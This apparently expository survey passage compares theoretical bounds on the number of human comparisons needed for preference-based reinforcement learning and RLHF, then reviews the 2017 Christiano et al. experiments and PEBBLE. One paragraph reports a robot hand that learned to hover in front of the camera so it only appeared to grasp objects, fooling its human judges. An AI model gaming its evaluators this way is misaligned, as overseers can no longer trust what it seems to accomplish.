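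The average loss over the rounds falls to ε after about κd³/ε² comparisons, ignoring a cubed logarithmic factor. This bound is linear in κ, so large gaps increase the number of comparisons much less than in the bounds with κ². However, the method needs more interaction with the environment, because each round includes a complete run of reinforcement learning. If one run takes a million steps, a thousand comparisons require a billion steps.

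### A count that doesn't depend on ε

All the bounds so far grow like 1/ε². Kong and Yang, in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (2022), prove that people need to answer only

Õ( H·dim² / Δ² )

questions, however small ε is. Here dim measures the complexity of the response model, which gives the probability of each answer. It is the larger of the eluder dimension and a similar measure based on how many functions it takes to approximate the class.

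A person sees one state-action pair and says whether the action is good or bad, which is easier than making a comparison. The true reward is 1 for a good action and 0 for a bad one. The answers can be noisy, but for every state-action pair, the probability of the answer "good" must differ from 1/2 by more than a margin Δ. If an expert is right at least 80% of the time about every pair, Δ is about 0.3.

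The learner first explores without any reward. It then selects questions one at a time from the pairs it has visited, choosing the pair on which response models that agree on the pairs already chosen differ most. This selection doesn't depend on the answers, so people receive all the questions in one batch. After about dim²/Δ² questions for each of the H steps, the remaining uncertainty about every response probability is smaller than Δ. The fitted probability is then on the correct side of 1/2 for every visited pair, so rounding it gives exactly the right reward. A smaller ε requires more exploration but no more questions.

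The table applies the bounds to the environment with 20 states, again without constants and logarithms.

| Method | Human answers, ε = 1 | Episodes, ε = 1 | Human answers, ε = 0.1 | Episodes, ε = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interface, unrelated rewards | 16.6 million | 80,000 | 1.66 billion | 8 million |
| Interface, dimension 5 | 65,000 | 80,000 | 6.5 million | 8 million |
| Good/bad labels, dimension 5, Δ = 0.3 | 2,800 | 2.4 million | 2,800 | 96 million |

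The number of labels is low only if the margin holds everywhere. With Δ = 0.01, the bound rises from 2,800 to 2.5 million, and a single borderline action can make Δ that small. Kong and Yang argue that a useful teacher should have a roughly constant margin. That is plausible for judging whether a robot has completed a backflip, but less so for judging an answer whose quality is a matter of degree.

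The number of comparisons would also not depend on ε if every reward were either 0 or 1. Against a reference with reward 0, people would prefer a bad action 50% of the time and a good one 73% of the time. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 280 votes per pair are enough to tell these apart for all 80 pairs with 95% confidence, or about 22,000 comparisons in total. With rewards on a continuous scale, two policies can differ by an arbitrarily small amount, so no fixed number of noisy votes is always enough to tell which is better.

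In Kong and Yang's simulations of a small tabular environment with a linear reward, choosing questions actively cut the number needed for a policy within 0.02 of the best from about 200 to 70. With Δ = 0.05, a policy within 0.01 of the best took about 150 answers and 2,000 environment steps. That seems like too few answers for such a noisy teacher, because if every answer were right only 55% of the time, 150 of them would carry about one bit of information in total. Either most answers were more reliable than the margin requires, or many policies in this environment are already nearly optimal.

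### Finding every compatible reward

A learner can find a good policy without knowing the rewards of actions that the policy never takes. If the environment changes, those rewards may start to matter. In *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback*, Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2026) therefore set the harder goal of finding all the reward functions that correctly predict people's preferences between any two possible episodes.

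If every episode could have its own unrelated reward, people would have to see each episode at least once, and 80 state-action pairs over ten steps make about 10¹⁹ episodes. The paper instead assumes that an episode's reward is the sum of its steps' rewards. The reward of a state-action pair may differ between steps, so the example has 800 unknown rewards.

For noiseless answers, an algorithm that fixes all its questions in advance needs at least HSA(SA − 1)/2 comparisons on the hardest problems, which is 31,600 here. One that can choose questions based on earlier answers needs at least on the order of HSA·log₂(SA), or about 5,100, because it has to sort the 80 pairs at each of the ten steps. Leaving out one necessary comparison can produce an error as large as the whole range of rewards, because noiseless answers don't reveal the size of the gap between two rewards.

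Under the Bradley-Terry model, H(SA − 1) = 790 exact preference probabilities would determine all the rewards up to a constant for each step, if people could report them. With ordinary votes, Drago and colleagues prove an upper bound of

Õ( S⁴A⁴H / (ε²V²) ),

where ε is now the largest error in any single reward, and V is the smallest value of p(1 − p) among the compared pairs. Their algorithm compares episodes that are identical except at one step, so the reward gap is that of a single step and the slope of the link does not collapse. It arranges the 80 state-action pairs for each step in a chain, ideally in order of reward. Since the order is unknown at first, it starts with all possible pairs and discards those that can't belong to a nearly optimal chain.

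Even with V at its maximum of 1/4, the bound is 6.6 billion/ε² for this example. The electrical-resistance calculation for chains gives only about 250,000/ε² comparisons to reduce the standard error of the gap between the two ends of each chain to ε, if neighbouring rewards are close. This leaves out the extra comparisons needed to find the right order and to reach high confidence in all 800 rewards, but these are unlikely to explain the 26,000-fold difference.

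The theorem assumes that the algorithm can construct any episode, so it doesn't count the episodes needed. Drago and colleagues call this a limitation and leave learning through interaction for future work. In an unknown environment, pairs of episodes that differ at only one step can be very hard to produce. If every state-action pair were equally likely at every step, two independent ten-step episodes would match on nine chosen steps about once in 10¹⁷ attempts.

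## A language model with a KL penalty, and the cost of large reward gaps

Each episode for a chatbot is a single response, a setting theorists call a contextual bandit. The learner can generate as many responses as it needs, so it is limited mainly by the number of comparisons it can collect. The KL penalty changes what counts as a good policy, and therefore how many comparisons are needed to learn one.

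### The penalized objective

Let μ be the starting model and let η be the inverse of the penalty strength β, so that a large η means a weak penalty. The learner wants the policy π that maximizes

J(π) = average of r(x, y) − (1/η) · KL(π‖μ),

where KL(π‖μ) is the average of log(π(y|x)/μ(y|x)) over prompts and over responses from π. Penalties are weak in practice. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, cite values of β around 0.01 to 0.02 for InstructGPT, which correspond to an η of 50 to 100.

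For each prompt, define the policy

π_r(y|x) = μ(y|x) · e^(η·r(x, y)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this into the objective gives, for a single prompt,

J(π) = (1/η) · log Z(x) − (1/η) · KL(π‖π_r).

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only if π equals π_r, so π_r is the best policy. If the starting model gives the two answers about South Africa equally often, the best policy gives GPT-4's answer with odds of 4^η to 1, which is 80% of the time for η = 1 and 94% for η = 2.

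The formula also gives the suboptimality of any other policy π. If π* is the best policy for the true reward, the penalized objective is exactly (1/η) · KL(π‖π*) lower for π than for π*.

### Why the loss is quadratic in the reward error

The learner has only a fitted reward, and its policy π̂ is the best one for that reward. Let Δ(x, y) be the fitted reward minus the true one. Then π̂ is π* with each probability multiplied by e^(ηΔ) and rescaled, and

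KL(π̂‖π*) = η · (average of Δ under π̂) − log(average of e^(ηΔ) under π*).

Let m and v be the mean and variance of Δ under π*. For small errors, the average of Δ under π̂ is about m + ηv, because π̂ favours the responses whose reward the fit overestimates. The logarithm is about ηm + η²v/2. The terms in m cancel, which leaves η²v/2, and dividing by η gives

loss ≈ (η/2) · v.

Halving the reward error therefore cuts the loss to a quarter. Comparisons cannot detect an error that is the same for all responses to a prompt, but such an error has no variance and so causes no loss.

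Without a penalty, the loss can be as large as the error. Suppose the starting model gives two responses equally often, the true reward gap between them is g, and the fitted reward reverses it to −g. A policy that picks the top-scored response loses g. With the penalty, the loss is g · tanh(ηg/2), which is close to ηg²/2 when ηg is small and close to g when ηg is large.

| True gap g | Loss without a penalty | Loss in the penalized objective, η = 10 |
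| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.046 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000005 |

Telling a gap of g from one of −g takes on the order of 1/g² votes. To keep the loss below ε without a penalty, the learner has to get the sign right for gaps of size ε, which takes about 1/ε² votes. With the penalty, it only has to do so for gaps of about √(2ε/η), which takes about η/(2ε) votes. The penalty reduces the number of votes needed only when ε is below roughly 1/η, because above that it is too weak to reduce the loss from a mistake.

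### The bounds and the two-stage algorithm

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, prove that both regimes are real. For any learner, some problem requires at least on the order of

min( η log N / ε, log N / ε² )

comparisons, where N is the number of candidate reward functions, or the size of a finite list that approximates an infinite class. With η = 10, log N = 100 and ε = 0.01, the first expression is 100,000 and the second 1,000,000, so the penalty makes a tenfold difference. The theorem itself covers only ε below 1/256 and η above 4. At ε = 0.001, which is within its range, the figures are 1 million and 100 million.

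Their algorithm comes close to this limit by collecting comparisons in two batches:

1. People compare m pairs of responses from the starting model. The learner fits a reward and computes the best policy for it.
2. This intermediate policy generates new responses, and people make n further comparisons. The learner fits the reward again to both batches and computes the final policy.

If rewards lie between 0 and B, it is enough to take

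m of order η²D² · e^B · log(N/δ) and n of order (η/ε) · e^B · log(N/δ),

where D² measures coverage. The first batch brings the reward error on every response below 1/η. After that, no policy that matters for the loss gives any response more than e⁴ ≈ 55 times the probability that the intermediate policy gives it. Responses from the intermediate policy therefore test the fitted reward in the right places, and the quadratic loss does the rest.

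Only the second batch grows as ε shrinks, but the first can be larger. Suppose the reward has 20 weights with about 150 possible values each, so that log N is 100, and D² is 20. If e^B and the constants are 1, the first batch takes 200,000 comparisons and the second takes 100,000 at ε = 0.01. The first batch is larger until ε falls below 1/(ηD²) = 0.005.

The upper and lower bounds depend on η, log N and ε in the same way, but perhaps not for the same problems. The lower-bound theorem shows only that the coverage coefficient of its hard problem is at most of order N, and a coefficient anywhere near e^100 would make the first batch impossibly large.

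This schedule is convenient for a company that employs annotators, because they work through two batches with one model update in between, instead of waiting for a new model after every few answers.

### Three kinds of coverage

D² is the largest possible ratio of the squared reward error on a single response to the average squared error over the starting model's responses. Both errors exclude any part that is the same for all responses to a prompt. For a reward with d features, D² is of order d if the starting model is well chosen.

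Older analyses of RLHF use a stricter measure, the largest ratio π(y|x)/μ(y|x) that any policy could reach. If the starting model writes some response once in a million times, this ratio is at least a million. D² can still be small if the response shares its features with common responses, because votes on those responses also determine its reward. If every response had its own unrelated reward, D² would be about a million too.

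An intermediate condition limits the ratio only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the starting model. Zhao and colleagues also prove a 1/ε bound under this condition, but in that bound the ratio multiplies the total number of comparisons, whereas D² affects only the size of the first batch. They leave open whether the ratio's effect could also be limited to the first batch.

### The 1/ε rate does not apply to the plain reward

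In all these bounds, ε is a loss in the penalized objective, which counts closeness to the starting model as a benefit in itself. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (Aminian, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) bounds both this loss and the difference in average true reward between π* and the learned policy, for the same algorithm. The bound on the penalized loss shrinks like 1/n, while the bound on the difference in true reward has a further term that shrinks only like 1/√n.

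π* maximizes the penalized objective, so small changes to π* have no first-order effect on that objective. They do have a first-order effect on the plain reward, which π* doesn't maximize. Take two responses with a true gap of 0.1, equal starting probabilities and η = 10. If the fitted gap is 0.09, the penalized loss is about 0.0001 and the plain reward falls by 0.002. Making the error ten times smaller reduces the penalized loss by a factor of a hundred and the loss of plain reward by a factor of ten.

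The penalty also keeps π* itself from reaching the highest reward. If the starting model produces the best response one time in a thousand, π* can fall short of that response's reward by up to ln(1000)/η, which is 0.69 for η = 10. To guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.01, η must be about 690. With log N = 100 and ε = 0.01, η log N/ε is then 6.9 million, more than the 1 million from log N/ε². A learner who wants the highest reward without the penalty has to weaken the penalty as ε shrinks, which brings back the 1/ε² rate.

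Aminian and colleagues also state their constants, which is rare. For a reward range of 1 and perfect coverage, their penalized bound is 128 · η · e⁴ · log(N/δ)/n. With the values used above, it guarantees a loss of at most 0.01 after about 700 million comparisons, whereas the formula without constants gives 100,000.

### Greedy sampling

A learner that collects comparisons as it goes usually needs to explore deliberately. If it always follows its current estimate, a few unlucky comparisons can make it permanently stop trying the best response. The standard remedy, called optimism, is to add a bonus for rarely compared responses, much like the one in UCBVI-BF. Computing such bonuses for large models takes a lot of computation.

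The KL penalty can make pessimism unnecessary, and Wu and colleagues prove that it can do the same for optimism. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy for any fitted reward gives every response at least e^(−η) times its starting probability, so the learner keeps trying all of them. In each round of their algorithm, people compare a response from the current policy with one from the starting model. The learner then refits the reward by maximum likelihood and switches to the best policy for the new fit, without adding an exploration bonus.

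The regret, which is the sum of the penalized losses over T rounds, is at most of order

e^η · d · log(NT/δ),

where d is the eluder dimension. Since the sum grows only logarithmically, the average loss per round shrinks roughly like 1/T, and the number of comparisons again grows like 1/ε. Without a penalty, the regret of any learner grows at least like √T on the hardest problems.

The drawback is that the bound grows exponentially with η. At η = 10, the policy may try a good response 22,000 times less often than the starting model does. For a fixed dataset, Wu and colleagues give an explicit bound of 6η · e^(2η+1) · C · log(N/δ)/ε comparisons, where C is a coverage coefficient. With C = 1, log(N/δ) = 100 and ε = 0.01, this is 1.2 million comparisons at η = 1 and 800 trillion at η = 10. At the penalty strengths reported for InstructGPT, the bound is too large to be useful in practice. In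 their simulations, which used six possible responses and η = 1, greedy sampling performed about as well as optimism, with a slightly higher total loss.

Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, remove the eluder dimension, which can be very large for rich classes of reward functions. When people give numerical rewards, the regret of greedy sampling is at most of order

η · e^(2η) · log T · log(NT/δ).

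The proof uses the fact that any two candidate policies give a response probabilities that differ by a factor of at most e^(2η), so past responses always cover the current policy to some degree. Wang and colleagues extend the result to comparisons, under Bradley-Terry and more general preference models. They also find that greedy sampling has the better guarantee when the penalty is strong, and optimism has the better one when it is weak. Real penalties are weak, so even if greedy sampling works well in practice, these theorems do not explain why.

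### When one response nearly always wins

The two-stage bound also contains the factor e^B, which Zhao and colleagues treat as a constant. This factor is 2.7 for a reward range of 1, 403 for a range of 6 and 22,000 for a range of 10. The bound by Aminian and colleagues instead has e^(4R_max), which is 26 billion for a range of 6, so part of the exponent comes from the method of proof.

The rest comes from the flat ends of the logistic curve, as with a single pair. In policy learning, though, one can choose which responses to compare. An error in a win rate translates to an error in reward 1/σ'(gap) times as large, where the gap is the difference in reward between a response and its opponent. This factor is about 4 when the two are of similar quality, however wide the reward range is.

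Many algorithms nevertheless draw the second response from the starting model. This is harmless when all rewards lie between 0 and 1. But suppose three responses have rewards 0, 8 and 10, and the starting model almost always gives the worst one. Compared with the worst response, the one worth 8 loses about once in 3,000 comparisons and the one worth 10 about once in 22,000. It takes about 9,000 comparisons to have a 95% chance of seeing the response worth 8 lose at least once. If people instead compared the two good responses with each other, a majority of three votes would pick the better one about 95% of the time.

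Li and Yan turn this example into a theorem. Suppose the starting model produces each of the two good responses with probability 1/20,000, the penalty strength β is at most 1, and the second response always comes from the starting model. Then with probability at least 1/64, the learner's penalized loss stays at or above 0.01 from the second round until about round 11,000. In those cases the good responses have won every comparison, so the fitted reward gives both of them the maximum. In general, the number of rounds this lasts grows like e^(R_max) if good responses are rare enough under the starting model.

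The theorem covers learners that add to the fit an optimistic bonus, measured relative to the starting model. Li and Yan include XPO (exploratory preference optimization, introduced by Xie and co-workers in 2024) among these methods. XPO adds the bonus to the DPO loss. The bonus favours reward functions under which some policy would do very well, so the learner tries responses whose rewards are still uncertain. Xie and co-workers proved a bound for XPO that grows exponentially with the reward range, and asked whether any efficient algorithm could avoid this exponential growth.

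Drawing both responses from the current policy isn't enough to fix the problem. VPO, another optimistic method, does this, but Li and Yan construct a problem where it fails, with three responses whose rewards are 1, 0 and 0. VPO measures its bonus relative to a fixed policy, which in this example mostly gives the best response. If that response doesn't appear in the first round, the bonus is largest when the fit gives it the lowest possible reward and gives at least one of the others the highest. The new policy then almost never produces the best response, and comparing the other two with each other gives no information about it. With probability at least 16%, the loss stays at 1/2 or more for e^(R_max/β)/2 rounds. The exponential arises here because the policy concentrates on the wrong responses, not because the logistic curve is flat at its ends.

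### Replacing the opponent

An algorithm called SE-POPO answers the question that Xie and co-workers raised. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, describe it as the first method for online RLHF whose number of comparisons grows polynomially with the reward range. (These are not the Chen and colleagues who bounded the error of nonlinear reward models.)

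SE-POPO has an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, called POPO, the second response always comes from a fixed opponent, and the learner looks for a policy that beats this opponent as often as possible. Its optimistic bonus is the win rate that the policy could achieve against the opponent, whereas the bonus in XPO is in units of reward. Win rates lie between 0 and 1 and people's choices reveal them directly, so no conversion through the logistic curve is necessary. After T comparisons, the average shortfall in win rate, relative to the best policy, is of order

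√(d · log(|R|/δ) / T),

apart from a logarithmic factor and a term that vanishes with the penalty. Here d is a dimension and |R| the number of candidate reward functions. The reward range does not appear.

A policy can win most comparisons against a weak opponent and still be far from the best policy. The outer loop therefore replaces the opponent with the policy that POPO has just found, and runs POPO again. Suppose the best response is worth 10 and the first opponent always gives a response worth 0, so the best response would win almost every comparison. If POPO finds a policy whose win rate is 20 percentage points lower, that policy wins about 80% of comparisons. If it always gives the same response, that response is worth about 1.39, and the policy becomes the next opponent. After six such replacements, the opponent's response is worth about 8.

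Once the opponent's responses are good, win rates against them determine rewards fairly well. Chen and colleagues prove that if a response is at most one unit better than the opponent's, the gap between its reward and the best reward is at most 20 · R_max times the gap in win rate. For a reward range of 10, this factor is 200, whereas the reciprocal of the logistic curve's slope at a gap of 10 is about 22,000. The algorithm moves up through intermediate responses, as in the measurement of a single large gap, but it finds those responses itself.

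With about R_max replacements, SE-POPO finds a policy within ε of the best after

Õ( d · R_max⁷ · log(|R|/δ) / ε² )

comparisons. Here ε refers to the plain reward, and the penalty has to be weak enough to vanish as T grows.

The theorem makes the strong assumption that the probability of one response beating another is linear in d known features of the pair, while the rewards also satisfy the Bradley-Terry model. If rewards are linear in some features, the probabilities generally aren't linear in the same ones, because the logistic function is nonlinear. Giving each pair of responses its own feature always makes the probabilities linear, but then d is enormous. Chen and colleagues extend the result to other preference models by replacing d with a more general measure of complexity.

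The seventh power is also large. The table compares it with two exponential factors.

| R_max | R_max⁷ | e^(R_max) | e^(2R_max) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 128 | 7.4 | 55 |
| 6 | 280,000 | 403 | 163,000 |
| 10 | 10 million | 22,000 | 485 million |
| 21.5 | 2.1 billion | 2.2 billion | 4.7 × 10¹⁸ |
| 30 | 22 billion | 1.1 × 10¹³ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |

Except at very small ranges, R⁷ is smaller than e^R only when the range R exceeds about 21.5, and smaller than e^(2R) only when R exceeds about 6.6. At a gap of 21.5, people would choose the worse response about once in two billion comparisons, and no annotator is that consistent. At a gap of 6.6, they would do so about once in 740, which is plausible for questions with a single correct answer. So whether the new bound beats an older one at realistic gaps depends on the exponent in the older one.

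### Results with Llama 3

Chen and colleagues compared SE-POPO with XPO and with iterative DPO, which applies DPO repeatedly to fresh responses and has no exploration bonus. All three methods started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and ran for three iterations. A reward model supplied the preferences in place of people.

| Measure after three iterations | Iterative DPO | XPO | SE-POPO |
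| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Win rate, held-out prompts | 72.4% | 73.0% | 73.3% |
| Win rate, AlpacaEval prompts | 91.3% | 91.8% | 92.4% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 36.1% | 38.2% | 40.1% |
| MT-Bench score | 8.28 | 8.21 | 8.39 |
| Average length of responses | 2,257 | 2,346 | 2,358 |

The reward model used in training also scored the first two rows, while the public benchmarks in the next two rows use a different judge. SE-POPO came first on all four measures, but it led XPO by less than one percentage point on the first two. Of nine academic tasks, SE-POPO did best on four, DPO on three and XPO on two.

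These results provide little evidence about the theorem, because the experiment did not vary the reward range or measure how many comparisons each method needs to reach a given quality. Chen and colleagues also ran a simplified version of SE-POPO, because computing the full bonus requires generating new responses at every training step, which was too slow. They prove that the simpler bonus has nearly the same guarantee when the penalty is weak, but they suspect that it encourages longer responses.

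A second experiment tests the choice of opponent more directly. It used iterative DPO and changed only the source of the second response. When both responses came from the current policy, the third iteration beat the starting model 91.2% of the time, compared with 89.4% when the second response came from the starting model. The difference in average reward was much larger, at −0.02 compared with −2.63. (The paper's table swaps these two rewards, but its text and main results support the order given here.) We would expect these results if a policy learns little from beating a weak opponent that it already beats nine times out of ten. The 2026 experiment with Gemma models addresses how much exploration saves at a larger scale.

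### A lower power, and an exponential that remains

Li and Yan reduce the exponent further with a simpler schedule. In each round, people compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and the learner also measures its optimistic bonus relative to the most recent policy. The opponent thus improves in every round. For a single prompt with A possible responses and no penalty, their regret bound implies that about

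(A³ · R_max³ + A⁴ · R_max²) / ε²

comparisons are enough, leaving out constants and logarithms. A cube drops below e^R at a range of only about 4.5. With ten responses, a range of 6 and ε = 0.1, the bound is still on the order of 100 million comparisons for one prompt, and it doesn't let votes on one prompt inform the rewards for another. Li and Yan name prompts as the next extension, and leave open how far the powers of A and R_max can fall.

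With a penalty of strength β, the regret of Li and Yan's algorithm grows like T^((β+1)/(β+2)), so the number of comparisons it needs grows like 1/ε^(2+β). For the two-stage algorithm and greedy sampling, the number grows only like 1/ε, but their bounds contain exponential factors. Li and Yan conjecture that removing the exponential dependence requires a slower rate.

For the penalized objective, a small example shows that some exponential cost is unavoidable. Suppose there are only two responses, A and D, with a true gap of R, and the starting model favours D by odds of e^(ηR) to 1. The reward and the penalty then balance exactly, and the best policy gives each response half the time. To find this balance, the learner has to measure the gap, and it has no intermediate responses to help. By the quadratic formula and the Fisher information of a vote, reaching an expected penalized loss of ε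 takes about

η / (8ε · σ'(R))

comparisons. With η = 1 and ε = 0.01, this is 64 comparisons for a gap of 1, about 5,100 for a gap of 6 and 275,000 for a gap of 10. No choice of opponent can reduce these numbers, because A and D are the only two responses to compare.

Li and Yan's bound allows for such cases through a factor κ^β, where κ measures how strongly the starting model favours worse responses over better ones. Here κ is e^(ηR), so κ^β is e^R. The example matters mainly for strong penalties. With a weak penalty, such as η = 50, and a gap of 6, the starting model would produce A about once in 10¹³⁰ attempts, so no learner would ever see it. The difficulty also disappears if the aim is the highest reward without the penalty, as in the theorem for SE-POPO, because the learner then only needs to know that A is better than D, which takes very few votes when the gap is large.

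## Simulated robots and Atari games in 2017: human labels against environment steps

For an environment with only 20 states, the bounds range from tens of thousands of comparisons to billions, but working systems have needed far fewer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used 700 human comparisons per task to train simulated robots to walk, run and swim, and 5,500 per game to train agents to play Atari video games. They presented this as the first evidence that learning from preferences could scale economically to state-of-the-art reinforcement learning.

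### How the method works

The policy and the reward model are separate neural networks, and three processes run at the same time:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the total predicted reward.
2. The program cuts clips of one to two seconds out of this behaviour and shows them to a person in pairs.
3. The reward model keeps refitting to the answers collected so far.

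The person picks the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the program discards pairs marked "can't tell".

The predicted reward of a clip is the sum of the predicted rewards of its steps. The fit uses the Bradley-Terry model but assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the probability of preferring clip A is 0.05 + 0.9σ(g), where g is clip A's predicted reward minus clip B's. If someone presses the wrong key on a pair with a gap of 10, the plain model gives that answer a probability of 1 in 22,000, so the fit would distort the reward a lot to accommodate it. The 10% allowance raises the probability to 1 in 20, so one mistake does little harm. But it also makes votes even less informative about large gaps. Measuring a gap of 6 to within ±0.2 from votes on a single pair would take about 960,000 votes instead of 38,900.

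The reward model is an ensemble of three models, each fitted to its own random resample of the comparisons. The program normalizes their outputs and averages them. To choose pairs for labeling, it draws ten times as many candidates as it needs and keeps those on which the three models' predictions vary most.

A quarter of the comparisons for each robot task come from an untrained policy. The rest arrive throughout training at a falling rate, which halves after the first two million frames. This gives the reward model a reasonable start and still lets people judge new behaviour as it appears.

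Christiano and colleagues also removed clues about the task from the environments. An episode that ends when the robot falls over reveals that falling matters, so they stopped episodes from ending early. They blacked out the score in the Atari games.

### Comparisons per million steps

A typical answer took three to five seconds, so each task with human labels needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

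| Task | Human comparisons | Who answered | Environment steps | Comparisons per million steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each of eight robot tasks | 700 | Contractors; an author for two tasks | More than 2.1 to 8.4 million | Fewer than 80 to 330 |
| Each of seven Atari games | 5,500 | Contractors | 50 million | 110 |
| Robot backflip | 900 | The authors | About 2.5 to 10 million | 90 to 360 |
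| Keeping level with other cars in *Enduro* | 1,300 | The authors | 4 million frames | 325 |

Two of the step counts are estimates. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports about 70 hours of simulated time for the backflip, which I multiplied by the robots' 10 to 40 steps per second, depending on the task. The range for the benchmark tasks is based on the paper's statement that people saw less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and assumes this holds for each task. In *Enduro* the agent acts once every four screen frames, so if the 4 million steps are screen frames, the ratio of labels to actions is four times as high.

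Christiano and colleagues write in their conference proceedings abstract that people saw about 0.1% of the agent's steps. That is too low for Atari. Each comparison shows two clips of 25 steps, so 5,500 comparisons cover 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of the total.

Fifty million Atari steps are about 930 hours of play, while the human labelling took roughly five hours. The costs were much closer because simulation is cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimate that one game took $25 of computing and $36 of labour at the US minimum wage, and they conclude that reducing the number of labels further already brings diminishing returns. The conclusion would be different for a task that needs expert judges, whose time costs more.

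### Where learned rewards matched the true reward

The benchmark tasks have a true reward, which is hidden from the learner and used to measure its performance exactly. Some labels come from a scripted annotator, a program that always prefers the clip with the higher true reward. The results for scripted labels are averages of three or five runs, but each result for human labels comes from a single run.

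On the robot tasks, training with 700 labels worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. With 1,400 scripted labels, the method did slightly better than the true reward, perhaps because the fitted reward credits behaviour that usually leads to success later. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as scripted labels to equally efficient, except on the four-legged Ant, where they did clearly better. The contractors had instructions to prefer an Ant that stood upright, and this proved more useful than the uprightness bonus in the hand-written reward.

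Atari was harder:

- In *BeamRider* and *Pong*, 3,300 scripted labels matched the true reward or came close.
- In *Seaquest* and *Q\*bert*, scripted labels came near it eventually, but learning was slower.
- In *Space Invaders* and *Breakout*, they never caught up, although the agent improved substantially.
- In *Enduro*, human labels beat the true reward. An agent exploring at random rarely passes another car, so the game's own reward gives it little to learn from, while people rewarded any progress towards passing.

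In most games, human labels worked about as well as scripted ones or slightly worse, and their results were often similar to those from 40% fewer scripted labels. The exception was *Q\*bert*, where the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

The human results on these benchmarks came from contractors whose instructions nearly stated the reward. For the Swimmer, the instruction was that the centre of the robot should move to the right as fast as possible. The contractors were therefore applying a known rule, which is easier than working out what they want.

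The backflip is a better test, since nobody had a reward function for it. OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing one by hand, and it produced a less elegant flip than an hour of comparisons did. DeepMind (2017) said that 30 minutes of feedback from a non-expert could be enough in some cases, such as backflips, but according to the paper, the researchers gave the feedback for the backflip themselves.

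More labels do not fix every failure. OpenAI describes a robot hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. This consistently fooled the people judging the clips, so more comparisons of the same kind would have reinforced the mistake. The researchers solved the problem by adding lines to the picture that made depth visible.

### Removing parts of the method

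Christiano and colleagues also removed one component at a time, using scripted labels throughout. Training went particularly badly when they collected all the labels at the start, because the reward model was then trained only on early behaviour and the policy moved on to situations where its predictions were wrong. In *Pong*, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without ever trying to score, and the rallies went on indefinitely. In the offline bounds, the same problem appears as poor coverage.

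On some tasks, choosing the pairs on which three reward models disagreed most did worse than choosing pairs at random. The variance among the models' predictions is a crude guide to how much a human label would improve the policy, and Christiano and colleagues left better criteria to future work.

On the robot tasks, the method would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same result with single frames instead of clips. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame. People need some time to understand even a short clip, so the researchers looked for the shortest length at which judging time had begun to grow in proportion to clip length.

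"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also tested exact scores in place of comparisons, fitting the reward model to the true total reward of each clip. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, where the wide variation in the scale of rewards makes the regression difficult. On Atari, where the scores gave little more than the sign of the reward, neither method was consistently better.

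### Why a few hundred comparisons were enough

The worst-case bounds cover problems much harder than these. The robots' rewards are at most quadratic in distances, positions and velocities. If ten features matter, the largest gap is 2, and a typical error of 0.3 in the gaps is acceptable, the large-sample formula for linear rewards, d/(γE²), gives about 1,060 comparisons, close to the numbers in the experiment. The agreement is only rough, because the reward model was a neural network that had to learn the features' role.

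The reward also changes smoothly with the features. A robot that moves slightly faster or leans slightly further earns a slightly different reward, so a judgement about one posture carries over to similar ones. The Atari reward model took images as input, which probably explains part of the eightfold increase in labels.

Each comparison also covers many steps. A robot clip lasts 15 to 60 steps and each comparison has two clips, so 700 comparisons constrain the reward on 21,000 to 84,000 steps. Clips are still much shorter than whole episodes, which keeps the difference in reward between two clips moderate and avoids the flat ends of the logistic curve.

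The scripted annotator makes no mistakes, so there is no noise to average out. If the reward is linear in d features, each answer rules out all the weight vectors on one side of a plane. The share of pairs that the learned reward puts in the wrong order then falls roughly like d/n, where n is the number of comparisons, so ten features and 700 answers would leave an error on the order of 1%.

Finally, the experiment required only good behaviour, and a robot can learn to run well without an accurate reward for lying on its back. Because people kept judging the current policy's behaviour, their answers corrected the reward where its errors would affect the policy next. On Ant and *Enduro*, labels that departed from the true reward even produced policies that earned more true reward than labels that matched it.

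### Fewer labels after 2017

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) combined comparisons with demonstrations. The policy starts by imitating an expert, then improves by training on rewards from a model fitted to both kinds of data.

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) reduced the number of labels needed without using demonstrations. Before a person compares any clips, the agent explores by itself, earning a bonus for reaching states far from those it has already visited. The first clips then show varied movement instead of random twitching, which gives the person more to judge. The agent also learns from old experience, which the 2017 method discarded because its rewards were out of date. PEBBLE recalculates all stored rewards whenever the reward model changes.

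With 1,400 scripted labels, PEBBLE performed as well as training on the true reward in three walking and running tasks. A reimplementation of the 2017 method, with up to 2,100 labels, did worse than the same learning algorithm given the true reward. The authors then gave labels themselves, teaching a backflip with 50 comparisons, where the 2017 experiment used 900, and teaching a four-legged robot to wave a leg with 200. Neither paper reports a score for its backflips, so the two counts are only roughly comparable. In another test, a robot trained on the hand-written reward for walking got the maximum score while using one leg, but walked on both after 200 human comparisons.

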